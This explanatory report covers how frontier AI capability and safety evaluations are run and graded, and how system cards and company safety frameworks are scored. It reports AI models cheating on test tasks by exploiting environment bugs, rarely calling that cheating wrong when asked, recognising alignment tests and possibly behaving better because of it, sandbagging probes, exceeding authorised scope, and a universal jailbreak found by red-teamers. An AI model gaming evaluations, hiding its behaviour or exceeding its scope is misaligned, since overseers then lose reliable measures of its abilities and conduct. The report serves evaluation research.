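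When a model fails a sound task, either it can't do the task or the testers didn't bring out its ability. A genuine success has no such ambiguity. Let S(h) be the model's true success rate with a particular choice h of prompts, tools and budget, and let C be the highest rate that any choice open to a capable user would achieve. Then

C = max S(h), so C ≥ S(h) for every h that the testers try.

Apart from chance error, the measured score is therefore a lower bound on capability. A score of 40% on a dangerous task is evidence that the model can do it at least 40% of the time, but a score of 2% is evidence that the model is safe only if the testers have good reason to think that S(h) is close to C.

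The gap can be large. OpenAI cites an AISI test of hacking on simulated networks in which increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI recommends that evaluators call such a result a lower bound and also consider the expected cost of a success. If each attempt costs $10 and 2% succeed, a success costs $500 on average, which a serious criminal could easily afford, so reporting only the 2% success rate would make the risk seem much smaller.

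Elicitation can also produce a score that is too high. If testers keep adjusting their prompts until the model does well on a set of questions, the final score partly reflects how well the prompts fit those questions. The score is then no longer a lower bound, because it would drop on new questions of the same kind. The Network recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% for tuning the prompts, and 20–30% that the testers don't look at until the final run. It calls tuning on the reported questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The drawback of splitting the questions is that a benchmark with 100 questions would have only 20 to 30 left for the result.

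### How the test set-up changes the score

Elicitation depends heavily on the harness, the software that gives a model its instructions, tools and memory. The clearest recent example is the testing of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from September 2026, on ARC-AGI-3. This benchmark consists of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories to fit in its memory.

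| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better at the lowest effort setting with the Provider Adapter than at the highest with the Standard harness. Both sets of results are sound, but they support different claims. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. The 99.9% score with the Provider Adapter is better evidence that Astra can solve such games, and an evaluator who had only the Standard result would have badly underestimated the model.

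Scores from the two harnesses can't be meaningfully compared. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. The outlet admitted making this mistake in its own coverage. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a big improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

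Developers know things about their models that outside testers may not. OpenAI's staff looked into Sol's low scores and found that the official harness was discarding the model's reasoning after every move and dropping its oldest moves from view. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that changing both behaviours raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. A developer has a motive to investigate a low score on a benchmark like this. In a safety evaluation it may have a motive not to, because a high score on a dangerous task can delay a release, so outside testers shouldn't count on the developer to point out weak elicitation.

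### Agreement between graders

Software can mark a multiple-choice answer, but an essay or a laboratory plan needs a human or AI grader. A basic check is to have two graders mark the same answers. The percentage on which they agree can be misleading, because graders who pass nearly everything will agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

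Here pₒ is the share of answers on which the graders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each grader gives each mark.

Suppose two graders check 100 answers for dangerous content. Both call 85 of them safe and 5 dangerous, and each calls another 5 dangerous that the other calls safe. They agree on 90% of the answers, but because each grader calls 90% safe, they would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Of the 15 answers that at least one grader called dangerous, they agree on only 5.

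The value of kappa also depends on the formula. Bean and colleagues used the Brennan–Prediger version, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of possible marks. With two marks, pₑ is 0.5 and the same 100 answers give a kappa of 0.8. Readers cannot interpret a kappa unless the report names the version used.

When an AI model does the grading, the Network recommends comparing its marks with human judgements on a representative sample. The two can agree and still be wrong, because graders can share a mistaken belief. Only an outside check, such as AISI's laboratory trials of AI-written protocols, can catch this.

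### When cheating decides the result

A grader may also see a correct answer but miss that the model cheated to get it. METR (2026) encountered this problem when it estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon on software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that it completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

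| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The lowest estimate is about a day and a half of work, and the highest is nearly seven 40-hour weeks. All three ways of treating cheating attempts can skew the estimate. A model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may underestimate the model's ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a long time horizon.

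METR did not consider any of the numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol was unlikely to be far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. This conclusion may well be right, but it rests mainly on evidence from outside the evaluation: the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that Sol's developer, OpenAI, had shared.

AISI measured cheating across several models. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the July 2026 post, covers hacking tasks in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters without going outside set limits. An AI monitor read through each model's actions and reasoning and flagged attempts to break the rules. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, each of the five models did 475 runs, and the rates of attempted cheating were:

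- GPT-5.4: 14.1%
- GPT-5.6 Sol: 12.6%
- GPT-5.5: 11.4%
- Claude Opus 4.7: 9.1%
- Claude Mythos Preview: 7.8%

These figures are lower bounds, because the monitor can miss cases. More capable models did not cheat more often, which AISI takes as a sign that the details of training matter more than raw ability. When AISI asked the models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. An evaluator therefore can't rely on a model's answers or written reasoning, and has to review what the model did. AISI says it reads transcripts by hand for all its published capability results and, to the best of its knowledge, none of them includes a successful cheat.

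An attempt to cheat changes a score only if it works and nobody notices. CAISI found in its own records that cheating had produced a successful solution in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, and at least 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified. Cheating at those rates would barely change an average score. It made METR's estimate unreliable because Sol cheated more and because the missing tasks were the ones that mattered most to the estimate. The rate alone doesn't show how much cheating has distorted a result, so an evaluator should also recalculate the result under each reasonable way of treating the cheating runs, as METR did.

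### Models that recognise a test

A model can also distort a result by behaving differently because it detects that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. Apollo gave the model information suggesting that high scores might block its release or lead its developer to remove some of its knowledge. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on two versions of the test and 99.6% on a third.

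Apollo then read the model's reasoning. It found moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) in 52% of the samples from this situation, compared with 0% of the comparison samples. There was little sign of sandbagging, but in about half the samples from this situation the model may have answered honestly because it recognised the test.

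The 52% figure applies to one model in one artificial situation, so it shouldn't be quoted as the rate at which models recognise tests in general. It also covers only what the model wrote. The Network points out that a model may recognise a test without writing so, and that measuring this is still an open research problem.

A model that recognises a capability test might underperform, which is another reason to treat the score as a lower bound. In a test of behaviour, it might act better than it otherwise would, so a good result may overstate how well it behaves. METR, which saw Sol reason about its test environment, was somewhat reassured that Sol's bad behaviour was easy to see. It wrote that it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

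### How much of the result is luck

*evalci (2026)*, a paper on software for analysing evaluations, warns that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. The standard error measures this kind of uncertainty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for a test with n independent questions and a success rate of p:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

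If a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right, the standard error of its score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from about 50% to 70%.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but many tests have several questions about one passage or several attempts at one task. Miller's correction for this is

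SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − p)(sⱼ − p))

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions from the same group, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of such questions. If scores within a group tend to rise and fall together, the sum is positive and the standard error grows. For groups of equal size m, a simpler version is

SE(clustered) ≈ SE × √(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between scores in the same group. Suppose the 100 results above came from 20 tasks with five attempts each, and the model either always or never solves a given task. Then ρ is 1, the standard error grows by √5 to about 11 points, and the interval widens to roughly 39% to 81%. The programme really has 20 results, even though it counted 100. On a real reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the correction roughly tripled the standard error.

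Repeating each question has limited value for the same reason. It averages out the randomness in the model's answers but not the randomness in which questions the evaluators chose. In an example where question difficulty is spread evenly, Miller shows that K repetitions multiply the variance (the square of the standard error) by (1 + 2/K)/3. Ten repetitions per task, AISI's usual number for its Trends Report, would cut the variance by 60%. More repetitions could never cut it by more than 67%, so reducing it further would require more tasks.

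When two models answer the same questions, evaluators should compare them question by question. The standard error of the difference is

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r · SE_A · SE_B)

where r is the correlation between their scores. If both standard errors are 3 points and r is 0.5, the result is 3 points rather than the 4.2 that comes from ignoring the correlation. A 7-point lead would then be statistically significant, though it would not have been without the pairing.

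Error bars also help interpret the cheating results. The gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 was 2.7 points, but treating the runs as independent gives a 95% interval from −1.5 to 6.9, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The 6.3-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview has an interval from 2.3 to 10.3 and is probably real, although accounting for repeated runs on the same tasks could widen the interval.

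All of these intervals concern questions beyond those in the test. ExecutiveGov reports that new NIST guidance, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on a broader population of similar ones. The guidance also shows how to estimate the difficulty of each question. For safety, accuracy on the broader population is usually what matters, because criminals won't limit themselves to the evaluators' questions. But no formula can widen an interval enough to cover kinds of question that the test left out.

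### What zero successes can show

The most reassuring result in a safety evaluation is that the model never did the dangerous thing, but the usual formula for the standard error doesn't work for this result. When the observed rate p is 0, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the true rate is known exactly.

To get a sensible upper bound, suppose the true success rate is p. The chance of seeing no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

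(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all 30 trials, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%. A model that succeeds at that rate would fail all 30 trials in about 5% of such tests. The approximation 3/n, where n is the number of trials, gives 10%.

| Independent trials with no successes | 95% upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
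| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The trials have to be independent. If the 30 trials are ten attempts at each of three tasks, and the model either always or never solves a given task, the evaluators effectively have only three trials and the upper bound is 63%.

A low success rate can still be dangerous when people can try many times. If the true rate is 1%, a test with 30 independent trials has a 74% chance of recording no successes, but someone who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

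The number of runs affects how much can be concluded from the results in model announcements. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorised scope in 0% of cases in a new test, while GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48%. That is a large difference on any reasonable number of runs. But Astra's true rate in that test could be as high as 9.5% if there were 30 independent runs, or 0.3% if there were 1,000. Even a low rate in the test wouldn't show how Astra behaves when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested.

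### From a score to a real risk

Even a precise score on good tasks is not enough to draw a conclusion about harm. AISI's red-teamers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 (one that works across many requests) that got the model to produce forbidden hacking content for the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. This shows that a skilled team could defeat the safeguards. To estimate how many criminals would manage it, an evaluator would need to know how much skill and time the attack took and how many people have both. OpenAI warns that testers can miss a severe problem if they assume too weak an attacker, or exaggerate one if they allow an unrealistic budget.

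The Network suggests using average accuracy to describe typical performance and worst-case figures to assess risk. A safeguard that blocks 99% of requests on average might block none of those about one particular weapon, and this failure would barely lower the average.

The most direct way to check the inference from test scores to harm is to measure something closer to the harm. An uplift study, for example, compares how well people do a task with and without the model. If a programme ran a few uplift studies alongside its cheaper tests, it could find out whether scores on those tests predict the uplift results. If they did, readers would have a reason to trust the cheaper tests even where no uplift study was run.

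### OpenAI's advice to outside evaluators

In its May 2026 recommendations, OpenAI asks outside evaluators to say which claim they are testing and to describe the tasks, the exact system, the budget and the elicitation. It also asks them to report how they checked for five hazards:

- Reward hacking, where a model gets credit through a shortcut (METR's and AISI's "cheating" largely overlaps with this)
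- Refusals that hide what the model can do
- Contamination, where the model has seen or can look up the answers
- Broken tasks
- Sandbagging

The company says it gives evaluators guidance on getting the best performance from its models, and access to the models' reasoning when a test requires it. It also asks evaluators who test capabilities to do at least a baseline run with Codex, its own coding tool, because users are likely to rely on the same interface.

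Most of this is good advice, and much of it matches what the Network recommends. The Codex baseline is a sensible minimum, but testers who used nothing else would find only the abilities that OpenAI's own tool brings out. The recommendations also don't explain how to test claims about a model's tendencies, such as whether it will deceive people. Those claims are the most in doubt when a model can recognise that it is being tested.

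Their biggest gap is that they set few limits on how flawed an evaluation can be. An evaluator could report that 30% of the tasks were broken and that the model refused another 20%, and still have fully followed the advice on disclosure. Readers would benefit from knowing about the flaws, but would have to decide for themselves whether the result still meant anything.

### Why minimum criteria are safer than an average

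Averaging an evaluation's marks for the seven parts can rank a worthless result above a usable one. Suppose an evaluation gets 9 out of 10 for six parts and 0 for scoring, because the graders counted cheating as success. Its result is worthless, but its average is 7.7, which is higher than that of a usable evaluation that gets 7 for every part.

This happens because an average lets strengths make up for weaknesses, and in an evaluation they often can't. Narrow error bars don't help if the tasks measure the wrong thing, and careful grading can't reveal an ability that the harness prevented the model from showing. Multiplying the marks and taking the seventh root would give A an overall score of zero, but a grader who gave it 1 instead of 0 for scoring would raise that to 6.6.

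A set of minimum criteria avoids the problem, because an evaluation that fails any of them can't support its claim, however good the rest of it is. The criteria have to depend on the claim. For the claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, a reasonable set would be:

1. The evaluators defined the ability before testing, and independent experts agree that the tasks measure it.
2. Experts have confirmed that the tasks are solvable and that the scoring accepts correct answers.
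3. The score has stopped rising with better tools and larger budgets.
4. A review of transcripts found no refusals, sandbagging or other problems that could explain the low score.
5. The upper end of the confidence interval, after allowing for related tasks, is below the level that would cause concern.

Showing that a model has an ability takes much less evidence than showing that it lacks one. A few genuine successes on realistic tasks can be enough, and weak elicitation doesn't matter because it could only have made the model look less capable. METR's test of Sol would fail these criteria as evidence of a precise time horizon, but it is still good evidence that Sol cheats.

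Minimum criteria have drawbacks. A pass mark gives evaluators little reason to exceed it, and somebody has to decide where to set it. Small organisations may lack the resources for every check, and the Network says it is still an open question which checks they should prioritise. A strict rule could also lead people to throw away useful evidence, so an evaluation that fails should still be published with a narrower claim. There is no harm in also grading the quality of passing evaluations on a finer scale.

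A programme could then publish the share of its evaluations that met every criterion and explain why the others failed. The invented programme with 40 evaluations, for example, might report that 25 passed and that 9 of the other 15 fell short on elicitation. Staff could use this information to decide where to put their time next, and it would help readers identify which reassuring results to doubt.

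## How published evaluation reports and company practices are graded

Checking an evaluation against minimum criteria requires transcripts, task lists and raw scores, which outsiders rarely see. They mostly have to rely on the system cards (also called model reports or model cards) and safety frameworks (company policies for managing severe risks) that developers publish. Several groups now grade these documents. Although the grades look similar, some measure how much a company discloses, others measure what it promises, and very few measure the quality of its tests.

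A report on a weak test can get a higher mark for disclosure than a report on a better one, as two biology benchmarks show. ProtocolQA asks a model to find errors that the test's creators planted in published laboratory protocols. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from SecureBio, asks it to work out what went wrong in difficult virology experiments, which often takes knowledge that scientists pick up by practice and rarely write down. Ho and Berg (2025), of the research organisation Epoch AI, judged VCT much more informative in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They doubted that ProtocolQA's planted errors resemble real ones, and pointed out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. But in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) graded reports for completeness, and OpenAI's account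 of ProtocolQA at least partly met 11 of 20 criteria, while Google DeepMind's account of VCT met 5 of 19.

### STREAM and three reports from 2025

Those criteria come from STREAM, a reporting standard that the same three researchers wrote with others, after consulting experts in government, universities and AI companies. Version 1 covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological knowledge. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups:

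- Threat relevance: the danger that the test bears on, the scores that would "rule in" or "rule out" a worrying capability, and a sample question with an answer
- Test construction: the number and type of questions, and how people or software graded the answers
- Elicitation: the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, and the prompts and tools
- Performance: typical scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions
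- Baseline: how humans did on the test, or another comparison if a human one wasn't feasible
- Interpretation: the overall conclusion, the evidence that would have overturned it, the time allowed for reading the results before release, and any notable disagreement

A report partly satisfies a criterion if it has every element on a minimum list, and fully satisfies it if it also has all or most of those on a longer list. A company that withholds a detail for security reasons can still get credit if an outside party vouches for it. Some criteria are alternatives to each other, such as those for human and machine graders, so the comparison counts 23 criteria rather than 28.

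For most of the tests, two authors scored independently, and then all three settled the differences, voting in a few cases. They also sent their judgements to the companies for comment.

| Report | Criteria at least partly met | Included | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) | 11 of 20 for ProtocolQA; 8 of 22 for a test with long written answers | Human scores on VCT; a clear account of how OpenAI had changed ProtocolQA from multiple choice to open answers | Labelled confidence intervals for VCT |
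| Anthropic's Claude 4 (May 2025) | At most 11 of 23 for any test | Human scores on VCT; thresholds for individual tests | Labelled confidence intervals for VCT; a sample from a private 33-question test on bioweapons |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | At most 5 of 19 for any test | Labelled confidence intervals for VCT | Human expert scores |

Of the 23 criteria, 8 were fully satisfied by at least one report, and another 8 were partly satisfied by at least one. No report met the remaining 7. None gave a sample question or full details of elicitation, or stated what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion about risk.

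Missing details can change what a reader concludes. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers learned that it had improved a bit. Reed and colleagues added human expert scores from other publications, and Gemini turned out to beat the experts on three of the six tests and to be plausibly level with them on the rest. (The comparison is rough for VCT, because the humans had taken a harder version.)

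A report can disclose a test's format and still mislead readers about the results. OpenAI's report gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same VCT score, 59%, and said that the models had to pick a single correct answer. A reader who knew only this would have wrongly concluded that o3 had not improved on o1. SecureBio later recommended a harder format in which the model has to identify every correct answer, and in that format o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had probably stopped distinguishing between strong models. OpenAI couldn't have followed SecureBio's recommendation, because it hadn't been published yet.

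These grades describe three reports from spring 2025, which were among the most detailed available, so they probably make the industry look better than it was at the time. All three models have since had successors.

### Who did the testing, and on what terms

STREAM mainly covers the test itself, while the template in *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) covers the people and circumstances behind it. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports, published between October 2023 and February 2025, from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive) on each of six contextual items.

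| Item | What a report should explain | Average mark |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What the testers examined and why, and when the findings will go out of date | 1.25 |
| Method | How they ran the test and how to read the scores | 1.15 |
| Review | Who checked the work, and how readers can report errors | 1.10 |
| Evaluators | Their expertise and background | 0.75 |
| Access and resources | What they could see of the model, and how much time, money and computing power they had | 0.35 |
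| Integrity | Who chose and paid them, and any conflicts of interest | 0.15 |

The template also includes justifications, limitations and assumptions, for which the average scores were 1.10, 1.30 and 0.56. Only 7 of the 20 reports gave any information on access and resources, and only 3 on integrity. No report got full marks on either topic. The three that covered integrity tended to describe the contracts of people who had supplied human baseline scores rather than those of the evaluators. No report specified when its findings would become obsolete.

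Outside evaluators did not do much better than developers on these points. Two joint reports by the British and American government institutes averaged about 1.2 across all the items, among the highest marks, and three METR reports averaged between 0.78 and 0.89. All five scored zero for integrity, which doesn't mean that anyone had a conflict of interest, because a grader who reads only the report can't credit what is stated elsewhere, such as METR's policy of refusing payment.

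The marks don't measure how well anyone carried out a test, as Staufer and colleagues acknowledge. A report that stated that nobody had reviewed it, and justified this, would get full marks for review.

### From a test result to a claim of safety

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) argued that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind usually don't explain why their test results mean that their models are safe. A company can omit this explanation even when it discloses everything about a test. Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch, a website that monitors what AI companies do about safety.

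For example, OpenAI set a "high risk" threshold for models that could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, then reported four tests of o3's biological knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 did so well on one that OpenAI said the test was reaching saturation, meaning it was becoming too easy to be useful. It matched or substantially beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of the threshold but had not crossed it.

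OpenAI didn't say what scores would have put o3 over the threshold, or how it used scores to estimate how much o3 would help novices. This gap in its argument looks worse given the later VCT results, in which o3 scored 44% and expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

o3 may have been safe even though it beat experts on tests, but those results didn't justify OpenAI's report in concluding that it was below the threshold. A commenter under the post argued that the tests of the time didn't require long-term memory or continual learning, which real projects need, so companies could reasonably set the bar very high. Ho and Berg similarly argue that a low score on a biological benchmark is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is ambiguous. An ambiguous score only supports the conclusion that the model might have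 crossed the threshold. Anthropic drew this more cautious conclusion about Claude Opus 4 five weeks later, and added safeguards.

Companies may also prefer to weigh all the evidence together instead of committing to a number. Reed and colleagues accept that there can be good reasons for this while the science is young. As a compromise, they suggest that a company publish in advance an indicative set of results that would signal higher risk, but still be able to revise its interpretation in light of new information.

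Stein-Perlman also complains that companies underestimate their models' abilities through weak elicitation. Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from a version of Claude on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, whereas METR got 0.51 from the same model, though Anthropic says the scores aren't directly comparable. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after it recalculated the score to allow several attempts. On one set of Meta's hacking tests, other researchers raised the success rate from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked, so they don't show how often such large errors happen.

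By mid-2026 the criticism was partly out of date. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies twice a year, records that OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as having reached the "High" level for biology. OpenAI said the model did not reach the next level, "Critical", because its scores on the most relevant tests were below thresholds set beforehand. According to Stein-Perlman, Meta had shared no results from its biological and hacking tests of Llama 4, but it published detailed results for Muse Spark in 2026. But the institute's reviewers found that companies rarely put numbers on the thresholds in their safety frameworks.

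### Whether the biological tests measure the risk

In an assessment dated 13 June 2025, Ho and Berg examine whether eight companies' biological evaluations are good evidence about amateurs making bioweapons. Their assessment is one of the few outside reviews of test quality, and it gives no marks.

Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Of the three most common sets, only VCT still had much room for higher scores. The other kinds of evaluation might have been better, but the companies described them so briefly that outsiders couldn't tell.

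In one Anthropic trial, people planned how to acquire a bioweapon with or without the model's help. Those with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set its threshold for "significant additional risk" at five times that score, or 125%. If the scale stops at 100%, no result could have crossed the threshold. Anthropic didn't report the maximum possible score, although publishing it seems unlikely to help anyone acquire a bioweapon. Stein-Perlman called the threshold absurd, while Ho and Berg acknowledged that it could make sense if scores can exceed 100%.

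The tests also left out the obstacles that sceptics consider most important. Making a virus takes manual skill learned at the laboratory bench, and equipment that is expensive and hard to buy unnoticed. Ho and Berg think sceptics may overrate these obstacles, since virologists don't single out manual skill as the main barrier and plenty of people already have access to laboratories. Ho and Berg concluded that the evaluations were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build bioweapons, but that nobody could rule it out, so Anthropic's extra safeguards were largely justified.

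They recommended laboratory trials with real participants, perhaps every six months. Panoplia Laboratories has since run one, a randomised trial that compared novices who had language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with novices who had only the internet. Such trials have not become routine. The Future of Life Institute found no human uplift trial for any of the nine flagship models it examined in 2026.

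### Grading whole companies

The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its Summer 2026 index, published in July, is the fourth edition and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts graded nine companies in six domains, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert decided how to weigh the 37 indicators, and not every expert graded every domain. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

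Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0). The best grade for risk assessment, the domain that covers evaluations, was also a C+. An A in that domain requires strong independent review. The evidence sheet lists "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies on the indicator for whether outside experts had checked a company's own dangerous-capability evaluations.

Outside testing before release is more common than outside review, and the Future of Life Institute's previous edition, from late 2025, allows a comparison.

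| Company | Overall grade, mid-2026 | Outside testing, late 2025 | Outside testing, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | UK AISI and Apollo Research | UK AISI |
| OpenAI | C (C+ in the index's text) | Nine named groups, for up to three weeks | Five named groups and some individual testers, for up to three weeks |
| Google DeepMind | C | Unnamed groups, for three to five weeks | Three named groups, for two to three weeks |
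| Meta | D+ | None mentioned | Eight named groups, some of which helped design tests |
| Z.ai | D- | A Chinese state research academy | None commissioned |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| xAI | F | Unnamed groups, for over five weeks | Not specified |
| DeepSeek | F | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Mistral | F | Not in the index | None mentioned |

Each column covers one flagship model per company, and the number of weeks is the longest continuous access any tester had. Some changes may only be changes in disclosure. xAI reported the five weeks in its survey answers for the earlier edition but didn't return the 2026 survey, so its testing may have continued or stopped. The institute can't verify what companies tell it, so the testing may also never have lasted as long as xAI said.

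The sheet also shows how much control companies keep over the reporting of outsiders' findings. OpenAI lets evaluators publish freely about a model after release if they test the released version, but they need its approval to publish anything about the period before release, and it has the final say on what goes into its system card. Google DeepMind writes its own summaries of testers' findings. OpenAI said that outside testing finished only after its own staff were using the model widely, whereas Meta said that its outside tests came before wide internal use.

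An overall grade combines all this with very different things, including military contracts, whistleblowing policies and scores on safety benchmarks. One indicator records whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and another whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Readers may reasonably want to know about the endorsement, but it gives them no information about the company's tests.

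### Grading promises

The nonprofit SaferAI grades only safety frameworks. Its study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores for each criterion range from 0% (no mention) to 100%, and a commitment worded "we will" scores higher than one worded "we may consider". Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others reviewed all the scores until few disagreements remained. The study publishes the quotation and reasoning behind every score, so readers can check them.

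Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Scores were low partly because the standard, which a SaferAI researcher helped write, is demanding. A framework that copied the best existing answer to each criterion would score 51%. SaferAI discloses that it also helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, although the Future of Life Institute ranks Google DeepMind well ahead. The two rankings can both be right, because Meta made firmer promises in its framework about modelling threats and monitoring released models, while the institute also counts research, testing and much else. Companies don't always do what their frameworks say, however. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. One of the 65 criteria is that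 the company doesn't interfere with outside evaluators' findings, but a company could score well on it and still decide which of those findings appear in its system card.

The scores are also becoming outdated, as they cover version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, which the company replaced in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute reports that four leading companies, including Anthropic, have since weakened or dropped promises to pause development. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

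Another 2025 study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues, comes closer to measuring follow-through. It scored 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023, and the results ranged from 13% to 83%. It counted only behaviour that companies had disclosed, so a company that kept a commitment without disclosing it would score as if it had broken it.

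The main instruments compare as follows.

| Source | Scorers | Evidence | Agreement between scorers | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reed and colleagues | The three authors | Three model reports, April to June 2025 | No rate given; discussion, then a vote if needed | Disclosure |
| Staufer and colleagues | The authors | 20 evaluation reports, 2023 to 2025 | No rate in the main text | Disclosure |
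| Stein-Perlman | One critic, no marks | Reports by three companies, to June 2025 | Does not apply | Reasoning and elicitation |
| Ho and Berg | Two analysts, no marks | Model cards of eight companies, to June 2025 | Does not apply | Test quality |
| Future of Life Institute | Seven outside experts | Public documents and a survey, to June 2026 | Unknown, because individual grades are confidential | A mixture, mostly disclosure and promises |
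| Stelling and colleagues | Two researchers, with two reviewers | 12 safety frameworks, 2025 | No rate given; revision until few disagreements remained | Promises |

None of them counts how many adverse findings a company received or fixed.

### How a published rubric can invite box-ticking

Companies can read these rubrics and add the details that earn marks. Suppose a report meets 8 of 22 STREAM criteria. Its developer then adds the number of questions, the answer format, the exact model version, confidence intervals with the number of runs, published human scores and one redacted sample question. The report could now meet 14 of 22, a rise from 36% to 64%, without anyone improving the test or running it again. Reed and colleagues point out that companies could copy some of the missing details from a benchmark's original paper.

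Readers would still be better off with the longer report. It causes problems if somebody treats the 64% as evidence of a safer model, or if writing up an old test takes time staff would have spent on a better one. Staufer and colleagues raise the second concern about their own template, especially for small organisations.

Rubrics can also reward developers for reporting less. STREAM grades only the tests that appear in a report, so a developer could raise its average by leaving out the test it had described worst. Changing "may" to "will" in a safety framework raises its score immediately, even if nobody acts differently. However, California can fine large developers up to $1 million for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to keep the wording vague.

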